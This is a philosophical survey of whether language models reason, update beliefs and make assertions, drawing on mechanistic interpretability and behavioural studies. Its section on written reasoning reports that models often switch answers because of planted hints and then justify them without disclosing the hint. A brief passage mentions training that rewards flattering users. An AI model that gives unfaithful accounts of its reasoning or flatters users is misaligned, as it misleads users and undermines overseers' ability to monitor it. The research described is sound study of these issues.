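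The taking condition may be too demanding even for people. If a thinker has to infer that his premises support his conclusion, that inference requires a further taking, and so on without end. Wright (2012) discusses a regress in his reply to Boghossian and concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference. For example, a small child who hears the front door and concludes that her father is home may have no view about whether the sound supports that conclusion.

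Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose a less demanding account. A *bare inferential transition* is a step between thoughts that have parts, as sentences have words. The step follows a logical rule built into the system, meaning a rule that depends on the structure of the thoughts and not on their subject. The step from "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" qualifies, because the same rule works for any subject. A built-in routine that went straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not qualify, because its rule would be specific to rain and streets. They argue that in making a bare inferential transition, the thinker already implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion, and does not have to reflect on it.

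Shea (2023) distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", which is content-specific because it works only for those words. A non-content-specific procedure treats many contents alike, and its states need not be structured like sentences. Shea thinks that human conceptual reasoning uses both kinds of computation. If he is right, finding that a model has memorised many phrases does not show that it never reasons.

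Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe how to tell inference from association. If someone convinces you that bananas are red, you stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. A mere association between bananas and yellow remains, and fades only after you repeatedly meet one without the other. Researchers can easily run the same test on a chatbot by telling it once that all the bananas in a story are red, then checking whether it changes its answer about what colour paint to buy for a picture of them. A chatbot that passes is not merely repeating an association between bananas and yellow. But it might have learned other associations from stories with oddly coloured fruit, so researchers also need to look at how it produces the answer.

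Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that their account does not address whether a conclusion is justified. Finding a bare inferential transition in a model would therefore show that it makes inferences, which we can check against logic. We would need a further argument to show that the model ought to make good inferences.

### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer to find the value of a letter in 17-line programs. Each line except the last sets a letter equal to a digit or another letter, and the last line names the letter to evaluate. For example, if a program sets k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. The transformer had to follow chains of up to four steps and ignore chains that did not affect the answer.

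The network learned this in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it learned the shortcut of giving the digit from the first or second line, where long chains often start. Much later, its accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9% on programs it had not seen in training.

To find out how the network did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the relevant chain. They copied parts of the network's internal activity from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. In programs where the shortcut failed, the digit passed along the chain one assignment at a time, in successively later layers. They also found that separate parts of the activity encoded digits and letters. Swapping only those parts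 had the predicted effect 92% of the time for digits and 87% for letters.

Millière and Buckner consider this a clear case of non-content-specific computation, because the procedure does not depend on which letters and digits the program uses. They leave open whether it is a bare inferential transition, which depends on whether the network's states are structured like sentences and whether the procedure is as robust as a built-in logical rule.

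The network still took the digit from the first line when the answer was there, and its general procedure overrode this shortcut only where the shortcut would fail. So even when a network has a general procedure, a correct answer does not show that it used that procedure. Because this network was trained only on these programs, the experiment shows what a transformer can learn but does not establish how a chatbot works.

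### A syllogism inside a language model

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, an early base model trained on ordinary text. They gave it the words "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probabilities of C and B as the next word. They found a circuit, a small part of the network, that favours C in four steps:

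1. Some components repeat the first premise, which favours the wrong answer, B.
2. Others register that B occurs in both premises.
3. Another component uses this to suppress B.
4. Further components carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the likelier answer.

Kim and colleagues then disabled the circuit's attention heads (the components that move information between words), and performance fell. When they disabled all the other heads instead, the circuit alone restored the original performance. The circuit also worked when they replaced the letters with numbers, or "All A are B" with "Each A is B".

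The circuit alone could no longer match the full model when the premises used real words and were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Disabling it still reduced performance. Kim and colleagues suggest that heads carrying knowledge of the world interfere with the circuit, but this result alone does not establish that, because removing heads that only interfered should have improved performance. Another of their tests gives better evidence that the subject matter affects the answer. Replacing "pilots" with another word does not change the logic, and the equivalent change with letters had almost no effect. With real words, it considerably reduced the model's preference for the right answer on average, though the effect varied widely.

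People are also influenced by subject matter, but this isn't usually taken to show that they don't reason. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and models tend to judge a syllogism valid when its conclusion is believable.

A circuit like this gives us a reason to count even some wrong answers as inferences. If a model has a general procedure for syllogisms but its knowledge of pilots outweighs the result, we can say that it reasoned and went wrong, which we couldn't say of a model that only had associations between words.

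Even so, it can be rational to resist a valid argument. Someone who knows that not all people are blond should reject the premise that all people are blond, and need not accept that all pilots are. Believing the premises while denying the conclusion, however, is inconsistent. The model's failure is therefore a reasoning error only if its task was to suppose that the premises were true.

The circuit also doesn't amount to a general grasp of logic. The model reached 60% accuracy on only four of the 15 forms of syllogism that Kim and colleagues tested, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. On another form, the model was right 4% of the time. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that the mind's own logic may differ from the textbook kind, so a patchy set of rules could still produce inferences. But a system that reliably suppresses a repeated word may have learned a useful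 trick with sentences rather than a rule for preserving truth.

Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in three other models of up to a billion weights and a variant in two more. Two small models, with 70 million and 160 million weights, had no stable mechanism. The pattern was almost unchanged in a version of GPT-2 Medium trained further on argumentative texts. So this procedure comes from learning to predict text, and base models can have it. On Shea's distinction, having this procedure is enough for general computation. Anyone who defines inference as reasoning with beliefs, as Boghossian does, must still ask whether a base model has beliefs.

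### Written reasoning

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before it produces the next token. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, which it then reads back as input. Developers now train advanced models to write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before answering. Millière and Buckner report that this lets models solve step-by-step problems they could not solve in one pass through the network.

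A reasoning trace may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful if the question influences the answer through the trace. When a trace is unfaithful, the model gets from the question to the answer without relying on the written steps.

Suppose a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. The model writes that 9:40 plus 85 minutes is 11:05, and answers 11:05. A researcher can change the written result to 11:15 and let the model continue. If it answers 11:15, the answer depended on the written reasoning. If it still answers 11:05, it may have worked out the answer separately, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists other standard tests, such as asking for the answer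 without any reasoning, rewording the reasoning, or replacing it with meaningless filler, where an unchanged answer means the model did not need the reasoning.

Researchers also plant hints, such as adding to a multiple-choice question that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C and then defends C without mentioning the professor, it has left out what changed its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models often do this. Relying on the professor might be reasonable, so the fault is in how the model reports its reasons and not necessarily in its reasoning.

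More recent findings are mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer right, and a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three models trained to write traces were substantially more faithful than models without that training, but the researchers used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. The effect of model size is also unclear. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* says that the perturbation tests found larger models less faithful, whereas *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* says that those tests generally found larger models more faithful.

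A trace can also help a model without describing anything. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal to treat a trace as an external part of the computation rather than as a message. The beads on an abacus similarly determine the result without explaining it.

*Position* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model's stated reason affected its answer. If a model says it recommends a hotel because it is near the station, the researcher changes the prompt to place the hotel across town and asks again. If the model recommends the hotel just as strongly, the location was probably not the reason. The paper suggests that developers could also train models to pass such checks.

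Findings that reasoning traces can be unfaithful matter most if we accept the taking condition, which requires a reasoner to take its premises to support its conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of this. A trace containing words like "because" and "so" would be the natural place to look for this in a model, but if the trace is unfaithful, what the model wrote did not bring about its conclusion. The findings matter less if reasoning requires only inferential transitions, which could occur inside the network whatever the model writes. Similarly, a person who invents a respectable reason for a decision may still have reasoned well in making it.

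*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between whether a reasoning trace is faithful and whether its steps are valid. To show that a model reasoned badly, a researcher needs a trace that is faithful but invalid. If an invalid trace had no influence on the answer, the model wrote a bad argument but may not have reasoned badly.

### Bayes' rule

Reasoning can lead someone to change her mind without learning anything new, as when she finds a mistake in her arithmetic. New evidence calls for a different kind of change. According to Bayesians, someone who learns *E* should set her credence in a hypothesis *H* to the credence she previously had in *H* on the supposition that *E* is true. Bayes' rule says how to calculate it:

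P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Suppose a bag holds 900 red marbles, 90 of them small, and 100 blue marbles, 80 of them small. If someone draws a marble at random, your credence that it is red should be 0.90. If you then learn that it is small, Bayes' rule gives a new credence of 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.17, or about 0.53, because 90 of the 170 small marbles are red.

The equation only relates credences held at one time, so it belongs with the coherence norms. The diachronic norm is the further requirement to adopt the new credence when the evidence arrives. Someone could have credences that satisfy the equation on Monday, learn on Tuesday that the marble is small, and irrationally remain 90% confident that it is red.

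### Why diachronic norms might not apply

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of this kind do not yet apply to language models, even those post-trained for truthfulness. One of their two reasons is that it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. People get evidence by perceiving the world or by learning from what others tell them, but language models by themselves do not perceive. Adding images does not automatically help, since a model trained on comic books would process pictures without perceiving anything.

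Their other reason is that when developers give a model a new belief by training it further or editing its weights, the change comes from outside and is not the model's own response to a reason. If a surgeon made a patient believe that he was born in Rome, we would not accuse the patient of reasoning badly. The patient's beliefs should still fit together afterwards, and Hofweber and colleagues say the same of an edited model. If developers edit a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but leave its belief that the tower is in France, the model's beliefs are incoherent, regardless of how they arose.

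This seems right about editing, but a model can also respond to new information without any change to its weights. During a conversation, a chatbot may examine a photograph of a broken boiler, or run a program and read the error message. Unlike the pictures in a comic book, the photograph and the error message depend on the actual boiler and program. If the chatbot first blames the thermostat and then blames the pump after seeing a leak in the photograph, it has changed its answer without being edited. Hofweber and colleagues also count communication as a source of evidence for humans, and a user who describes a leak is communicating.

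Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and it gave a 99.9% probability that a marble drawn at random was red. When they added that the drawn marble was small, the probability fell to zero, as Bayes' rule requires. However, ChatGPT then called blue only "highly likely", which is inconsistent with a zero probability of red. They add that many people update badly and still have beliefs, so poor updating would make a model irrational rather than arational.

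A norm of revision can apply to a chatbot within a conversation, even if the model keeps nothing afterwards, because its internal activity changes as it reads and its later answers depend on that change. One could object that the model never changes its mind, since its weights already determined what it would say with and without the news that the marble is small, and reading the news only selected one of these answers. A mismatch between the two answers would then be a fault in the model's standing dispositions, and no belief would have been revised. But a person's brain may also settle in advance how she would react to a piece of news, and she still changes her mind when she hears it.

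When a user writes that a marble is small, the model's evidence is that the user wrote this, which is weaker evidence than the fact itself if users make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot is 90% confident of an answer, and the user asks, "Are you sure?" If users ask this twice as often about wrong answers as about right ones, the chatbot's odds should fall from 9:1 to 9:2, and its confidence to about 82%. Giving up the answer would be an overreaction. How well particular models do on tests of updating is a separate matter.

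### Whether a model has evidence for what it already believes

Cappelen and Dever hold that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. A critic may object that a model can only take people's word for things, whereas we can check what we see by touching it. Cappelen and Dever reply that one can check testimony against more testimony, and that having several kinds of evidence is not essential. This reply matters less for models with tools, which can also test a claim by running a program.

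A model's evidence is harder to identify when nobody has told it anything in the conversation. If a user asks for the capital of Mongolia, ChatGPT answers Ulaanbaatar. Cappelen and Dever reject the simple explanation that it read this in its training text, because at that stage the model did not understand English. They suggest instead that it believes what it is inclined to say, and that the inclination is its evidence. They compare this to our sense that a sentence is ungrammatical, which comes from long exposure to a language and which we trust without being able to state the rule.

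The comparison with grammar is weaker than it looks, because a speaker's sense of what is grammatical is a good guide largely because grammar depends on how speakers use the language, while the capital of Mongolia does not depend on what anyone is inclined to write. The view also risks supplying every belief with its own evidence. If a model is inclined to say something because it believes it, and the inclination supports the belief, then even an invented record for walking across the English Channel has some support. Cappelen and Dever could answer that other evidence can outweigh an inclination, and that inclinations count only where training has made them reliable. They also allow that an inclination may be evidence only in an extended sense.

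They also point out that ChatGPT can give reasons for its opinions. When they asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it cited the band's abrasive sound and its lyrics about taboo subjects. These are good reasons, but the model may have produced them after reaching its answer, as it can with an unfaithful trace. A researcher would have to check whether the model's opinion depends on the reasons it gives.

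The case for diachronic norms is therefore stronger for what a post-trained model learns during a conversation than for what it already believed when the conversation began. For some base models, the objection about evidence is also weaker than it first appears. If a base model's states represent documents and their authors, the text it reads is direct evidence about those documents and authors. The April Fools' greeting, for example, is strong evidence that the pamphlet's author was joking. Whether the model ought to revise anything in response depends on whether those states are beliefs.

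## Assertion and its norms

To assert something is to put it forward as true. A sincere flat-earther who writes that ships vanish at the horizon because our eyes are weak is asserting it, but someone who writes the same sentence as an April Fools' joke is only pretending to. Chatbots write many sentences that look like assertions, and people criticise the false ones as though a speaker had broken a rule.

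Philosophers disagree about which rule governs assertion. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) lists four proposals: someone may assert a proposition only if she knows it, only if she believes it, only if she is justified in believing it, or only if it is true. Suppose a woman tells a tourist that the museum is open. If she checked today's timetable but a burst pipe has since closed the building, she meets the belief and justification norms but breaks the truth and knowledge norms. If she makes up an answer and happens to be right, she meets only the truth norm.

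We can check whether a chatbot's sentences are true without settling whether it has a mind. But a system without beliefs could never meet the belief norm, or the knowledge norm if knowing something requires believing it. If the belief norm applied to such a system, the system would break it even when it correctly named the capital of France. It seems more natural to say that the norm does not apply.

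Many philosophers also think that an utterance is an assertion partly because it is subject to such a norm, just as pushing a piece of wood is a chess move partly because the rules of chess apply to it. A tournament player who slides a bishop straight down the board makes an illegal move, but a toddler who does the same does not, because she isn't playing chess. A lie is still an assertion, because the liar is subject to the norm even while breaking it.

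If these philosophers are right, we cannot say whether language models assert well until we know whether they assert at all. Suppose a chatbot writes that a pharmacy closes at eight when it closes at six. If the chatbot is under a norm that requires truth, it has made a bad assertion. If it isn't under any norm of assertion, the sentence is still false and the user may make a wasted trip, but the chatbot has not made an improper assertion. A chatbot that wrote only true sentences also might not be asserting any of them.

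### The case for chatbot assertion

One of Williams and Bayne's three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously is that informing people seems to be part of what a chatbot's sentences are for. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say such sentences have "descriptive functions", which a model may acquire when developers train it to be correct. People also keep using chatbots because their answers are informative often enough.

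Another reason is that chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings, quoting people and playing characters. People say that a chatbot hallucinated if it invents a court case in a legal memo, but not if it invents one in a detective story. This difference makes sense if the chatbot presents the case as a fact in the memo but not in the story.

Chatbots also behave like speakers who stand by what they say. If a user challenges an answer, a good chatbot will usually defend it, explain it or take it back, and it usually avoids contradicting the answer in its next sentence. A talking clock does none of this. However, models learn from text in which people defend and retract their claims, so they might reproduce the behaviour without making claims of their own. Williams and Bayne therefore treat the behaviour only as an initial reason to take seriously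 the idea that chatbots make assertions.

### Understanding, attitudes and other minds

Someone who sounds out a Finnish sentence without knowing what it means hasn't asserted it. Critics say chatbots are in the same position, especially those that have only processed text. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person can partly understand the word "red" from how it connects to other words, and concepts such as addition or gene depend little on the senses. They add that most leading chatbots now process images and sound as well as text.

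A speaker can understand a sentence and say it without asserting it. A sound engineer who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone understands the words but isn't telling anyone about Chad. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding whether to say what one believes or something else. Liars assert things they don't believe, so an asserter needs only the capacity for belief and an intention to say something. The question of whether models have beliefs to express came up earlier.

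On intentions, Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states that represent a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. Researchers could start or stop the task across many prompts by altering these states. Such a state guides action somewhat as an intention does, but it is weak evidence for the kind of intention that assertion needs, because an intention to translate is not an intention to tell anyone anything.

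Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the objection further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They consider the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" and "her" could each refer to either woman. When a person says this, the speaker's intention determines what they mean. They argue that a language model has no such intention, so nothing determines what its sentence means and it has not asserted anything. They extend the argument to unambiguous words, because the same sounds and marks could have belonged to a different language.

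Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, agrees that models lack intentions but denies that meaning always requires them. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without any complicated intention about what her listener should recognise. Maps have no intentions, yet they can be correct or incorrect. But a map has a mapmaker, so this comparison is less helpful for text that nobody composed. Interpretationists would instead question whether models lack intentions. If a model consistently goes on to describe Sita as short-sighted and Maya as having perfect eyesight, the best explanation of its text might be that it meant Sita's glasses.

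According to the philosopher Paul Grice, communicating also requires thinking about the listener's mind. A speaker must intend the listener to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to hold the belief partly because of that recognition. Williams and Bayne report that language models reasoned unreliably about other people's minds in detailed studies from 2023 and 2024. Those studies tested older models, and Grice's standard may be too high even for human adults. For example, a man who tells his wife that there is coffee in the pot rarely thinks about what she thinks he intends.

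### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

Some philosophers think that a speaker comes under the norms of assertion only by understanding them or committing to them. If so, the objection that chatbots are not under the norms is largely the objection about understanding and attitudes again. Butlin and Viebahn offer a different account, on which something can assert only if those it talks to can sanction it for breaking the norms. Williams and Bayne set out three conditions for this:

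1. The people it talks to keep track of its credibility.
2. It is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for it.

Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots meet the tracking condition, because users can notice how reliable a chatbot is. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to their own credibility, since human judgements of it shape them during post-training. But they argue that losing credibility is not bad for any current chatbot. It would be bad only if the chatbot had interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to believe either of current chatbots.

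One argument that interests matter uses an imagined thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its reliability, and it responds to their complaints. Yet it seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it.

Williams and Bayne agree that the thermometer doesn't assert anything but point out that it lacks much more than interests. It can't explain or defend a reading or switch from reporting to joking, and it has nothing like a belief. If engineers added all of these, they think, it would be less obvious that the thermometer couldn't even partly assert something. This is a good reply, because the example could show that interests are essential only if the thermometer lacked nothing else.

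A person who doesn't care about her reputation is a closer case. If a dying woman with nothing to gain from being believed tells a visitor that the last bus has gone, she still seems to assert it. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that distrust might hurt her even then, for example if nobody believed her when she asked for help. That reply is plausible, but it shows that their test depends on what kind of thing the speaker is and very little on what is at stake when she speaks.

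It is also debatable whether chatbots are sensitive to their credibility in the right way. If users stop trusting a model, it can respond to a complaint within a conversation, but its weights stay the same until developers retrain it. The company that sells the chatbot loses customers and certainly has interests, so perhaps the company is making the assertions.

### Assertion by proxy

Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Williams and Bayne retell his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong closing time, we can similarly say that the pharmacy misinformed the customer. Green and Michel describe a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and implicitly endorses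 whatever the system writes.

The proposal works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. When a user asks ChatGPT when the pharmacy closes, the pharmacy has said nothing, and nobody at OpenAI has a view on the matter. Williams and Bayne therefore object that it is usually unclear whom, if anyone, the chatbot speaks for.

They also describe a problem that Butlin and Viebahn raise even in the police department example. Some proxies only read out a script and assert nothing themselves. Others, such as a press officer who answers questions in her own words, make assertions about what their employer thinks, and people can blame them for getting it wrong. If chatbots are like script readers, the theory doesn't account for how they differ from talking clocks. If they are like press officers, they need understanding, attitudes and whatever else assertion requires, so every objection to chatbot assertion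 applies again.

Thinking of a company's chatbot as a script reader still helps in deciding whom to blame. The norm then applies to the company, which should not have stated a closing time without checking it. But this is no evidence that the chatbot itself is subject to a norm.

### Assertion as make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's text is literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe. People can learn about the real world from such games. If a teacher says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, pupils who pretend that Italy is a boot will learn where the town is. In the same way, a user who asks when a pharmacy closes can learn the answer by pretending that someone has told her.

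Mallory uses the theory to argue that people who talk to machines need not be deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He thought programs like this could cause delusions. On Mallory's view, the secretary could make believe that ELIZA was listening while knowing that it was a program.

If chatbot assertion is only make-believe, a chatbot that gives the wrong closing time has broken no norm. A character in the make-believe has said something false, and the chatbot itself is an instrument that has given a bad reading. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats chatbots as better props than calculators but sees no deep difference between the two as speakers. They think a chatbot really is closer to a human speaker than a calculator is.

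### Changing the concept

In their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that theories of language are too closely tied to human beings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. They find it natural to say that the system *says* Lucie has a low credit score. Williams and Bayne quote Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that current theories of assertion are probably "parochial", and their prediction that a more abstract concept would fit machines.

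Williams and Bayne doubt that this will work. Someone would have to develop the new theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, and they say that Cappelen and Dever do neither. Also, a credit-scoring network can't defend or retract a score, so if its output counts as an assertion, asserting something no longer involves being ready to do these things. We would then need a new argument that any norm of human assertion applies to assertions in this new sense.

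### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to small children. A toddler who has taken a few wobbly steps is somewhere between a walker and a non-walker. Similarly, when someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and she probably has little idea of her listener's mind or her own reputation. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion*, which has some features of assertion, or has them only to a limited degree.

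They think current chatbots are proto-asserters too, which lets them accept much of what the critics say. A chatbot may understand a word only partly, have states that are only somewhat like beliefs, and be open to sanction only in a loose sense. If so, it falls short of full assertion but is still unlike a talking clock. They do not claim chatbots closely resemble toddlers. A chatbot may understand norms of assertion better than a toddler, while a toddler has other advantages.

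Green and Michel regard speech acts such as asserting, promising and betting as all-or-nothing. Child development counts against this, since it would be surprising if a child became an asserter at one particular moment. Still, the gradual growth of her abilities doesn't explain what it means for a norm to apply to her partly. One sensible answer is that we use the norm to teach her before we use it to blame her. When a toddler calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, her father corrects her because what she said is false, but he doesn't accuse her of making an irresponsible claim.

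Leighton draws a related distinction between responding to norms and owning them. A chatbot that withdraws the wrong closing time after a correction is responding to a norm. To own the norm, it would have to treat the closing time as a commitment that others could hold it accountable for, and Leighton thinks current models do not. So a chatbot could be open to correction without being open to blame. This seems the most defensible of the middle positions, though it leaves open how responsive to correction a system must be for its sentences to count as assertions of any kind.

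### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots can't assert because we don't owe them a certain kind of respect. The argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have *discursive respect* for the listener.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful human assertions do.
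5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. Someone who has it will try to say what is relevant, informative and true. It doesn't require admiration. A boxer respects an opponent's left hook by taking it into account when deciding what to do, whatever he thinks of the opponent.

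Almotahari argues that models lack discursive respect by considering what we would owe them if they had it. When two people work on something together and one has this respect for the other, fairness requires the other to return it. A man who walks off while his friend is mid-sentence owes her an apology or an explanation, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for him.

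A defender of chatbots might say that they make "quasi-assertions", which rest on "quasi-respect". Almotahari replies that any state with the same role in conversation as respect would create the same obligation, so changing the name doesn't help. Some people feel that they should be polite to chatbots, which he compares to the discomfort players may feel about hurting a video game dog that they know isn't real. He allows that small children assert things in the everyday sense, although they may not be able to cooperate in the required way. His argument concerns a narrower kind of speech, which passes on knowledge as part of a joint inquiry.

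The weak point is the step from our owing a chatbot nothing to its lacking discursive respect. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots nothing because rudeness can't harm them. But discursive respect, as he defines it, requires only that a speaker weigh the listener's goals properly and act on them. A chatbot might do this every time even if it can't be harmed, so closing the tab would be harmless whether or not the chatbot had discursive respect. He could add that only something vulnerable to harm can have discursive respect, but it would then be harder to see why a cooperative speaker must have it.

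### The charge of bullshit

Another complaint is that chatbots produce bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who tries to hide it. Almotahari traces the charge to training that rewards plausible text, whether or not it is true.

The charge that language models are bullshitters, indifferent to truth, fits base models better than chatbots that developers have also rewarded for correct answers. Even a chatbot that has learned to guess does best by picking the answer most likely to be correct, so it isn't indifferent to truth. The charge fits best where training rewarded something else, such as flattering the user.

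Almotahari thinks the charge of bullshitting may be too kind to language models. A bullshitter knows that truth is supposed to govern what people claim, but ignores this. Almotahari argues that if models are incapable of discursive respect, they don't even understand that truth has this role. Calling a chatbot a bullshitter would then be the same kind of mistake as calling a toaster irrational, because the accusation makes sense only if the chatbot is the sort of thing that could have made an honest claim instead.

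### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves of the sentence may be true. It isn't absurd to say that it is raining and that someone else doesn't believe it. A common explanation is that a person who asserts something represents herself as believing it, and the second half of Moore's sentence denies that she believes it. If so, the sentence should not be absurd when she only reads it aloud, without asserting it.

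Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise this. They used eleven models with downloadable weights, from three families, and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with its reasoning mode on and off. They took 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and added one of three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". They then asked each model whether a speaker who said the sentence made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, as people do.

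In every family, the models accepted reworded versions, such as "but I don't think it is", no more often than the original, which suggests they had not simply memorised that sentences of this form are odd. Zheng and colleagues then kept the words the same but made Robin a pupil who had to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted each sentence in this setting.

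| Sentence | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with its first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| An ordinary sentence ("… but that's okay") | +6 | +15 |
| A Moore sentence that is not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |

If the classroom setting had made the models more lenient in general, the other two sentences should have gained as much. Most of the models therefore seem to distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

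#### Which norm the models expect people to follow

Zheng and colleagues also described twelve situations to the models and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four things. In one situation, the gate is closed but Robin has no evidence or opinion about whether it is. No model predicted that she would say it is closed, although that would be true. Their predictions therefore fit a stricter norm than the truth norm.

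The belief norm and the justification norm differ when a speaker doesn't believe what her evidence supports. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but her fear makes her believe that it isn't. The belief norm allows her to say "It isn't safe", while the justification norm allows her to say "It's safe, but I don't believe it is". Predictions from Claude and from two of the three families (Qwen and Gemma) agreed best with the belief norm. With reasoning on, predictions from the K2 family agreed equally well with both.

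The models rated how likely Robin was to say each thing, so their ratings are not yet evidence about what they think she *ought* to say. Frightened people probably do tend to say that a walkway isn't safe, and someone could predict that Robin would say so while believing she should keep quiet.

#### Reasoning about a speaker, or recalling a rule

Next, the researchers reversed the question, telling the models what Robin had said and asking which situation she was likely to be in. A listener who reasons about speakers should consider only situations in which they would expect Robin to say that sentence. The models often considered others. For Moore's sentence, the rate of such mismatches ranged from 2% to 34% across model families with reasoning off, and from 27% to 58% with reasoning on. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models do not judge the sentence by reasoning about the speaker.

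The mismatch may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted small probabilities as zero. For example, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on gave Moore's sentence a 4% share of the ratings in the frightened-walker case, and they treated this as ruling the sentence out. But the model's shares for that sentence add up to only 0.26 over all twelve situations. If the situations are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the frightened walker a probability of 0.04 / 0.26, or about 15%, once Robin has said the sentence. The model's own figure was 17%. The fit is worse elsewhere. For Robin reading aloud, the same calculation gives 23%, and the model's figure was 10%. (The cut-off has a purpose, since a model may give a small rating to something it regards as impossible.)

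The models' written reasoning separately gives some support to Zheng and colleagues' conclusion. The researchers collected 1,741 reasoning traces and used another language model to classify the steps. In 70% of the traces without context, the model rejected the sentence by citing a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, or by naming Moore's paradox. None went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she might properly assert. Claude Haiku cited the rule in every trace about the walkway and rejected the sentence on that basis in about half of them, although the context was supposed to make the sentence acceptable. Such traces may not reflect how the models reached their answers, as the researchers acknowledge, and larger models may behave differently.

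Even perfect results would not show that a model is under a norm of assertion, because in this study Robin makes the assertions and the models only comment on them. But some philosophers hold that a speaker has to understand the norms, and the study gives some evidence that models can meet that requirement, at least in the form of a rule they have learned. It is also weak evidence against Almotahari's suggestion that models don't grasp how truth and belief bear on what people say. To find out how models treat their own claims, a researcher could ask a chatbot factual questions, separately measure its confidence, and check whether it still answers without hedging when its confidence is low.

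### Base models

Much of the case that chatbots make assertions does not extend to base models, which have had no further training after pretraining. Butlin and Viebahn argue that a base model's sentences have no descriptive function, so it fails their test whether or not it can be sanctioned. A base model may continue an argument between two people, writing both a claim and an attack on it, but it doesn't reliably defend either position as its own. The models in the Moore's paradox study all had a reasoning mode, which comes from later training, so the results do not cover base models either.

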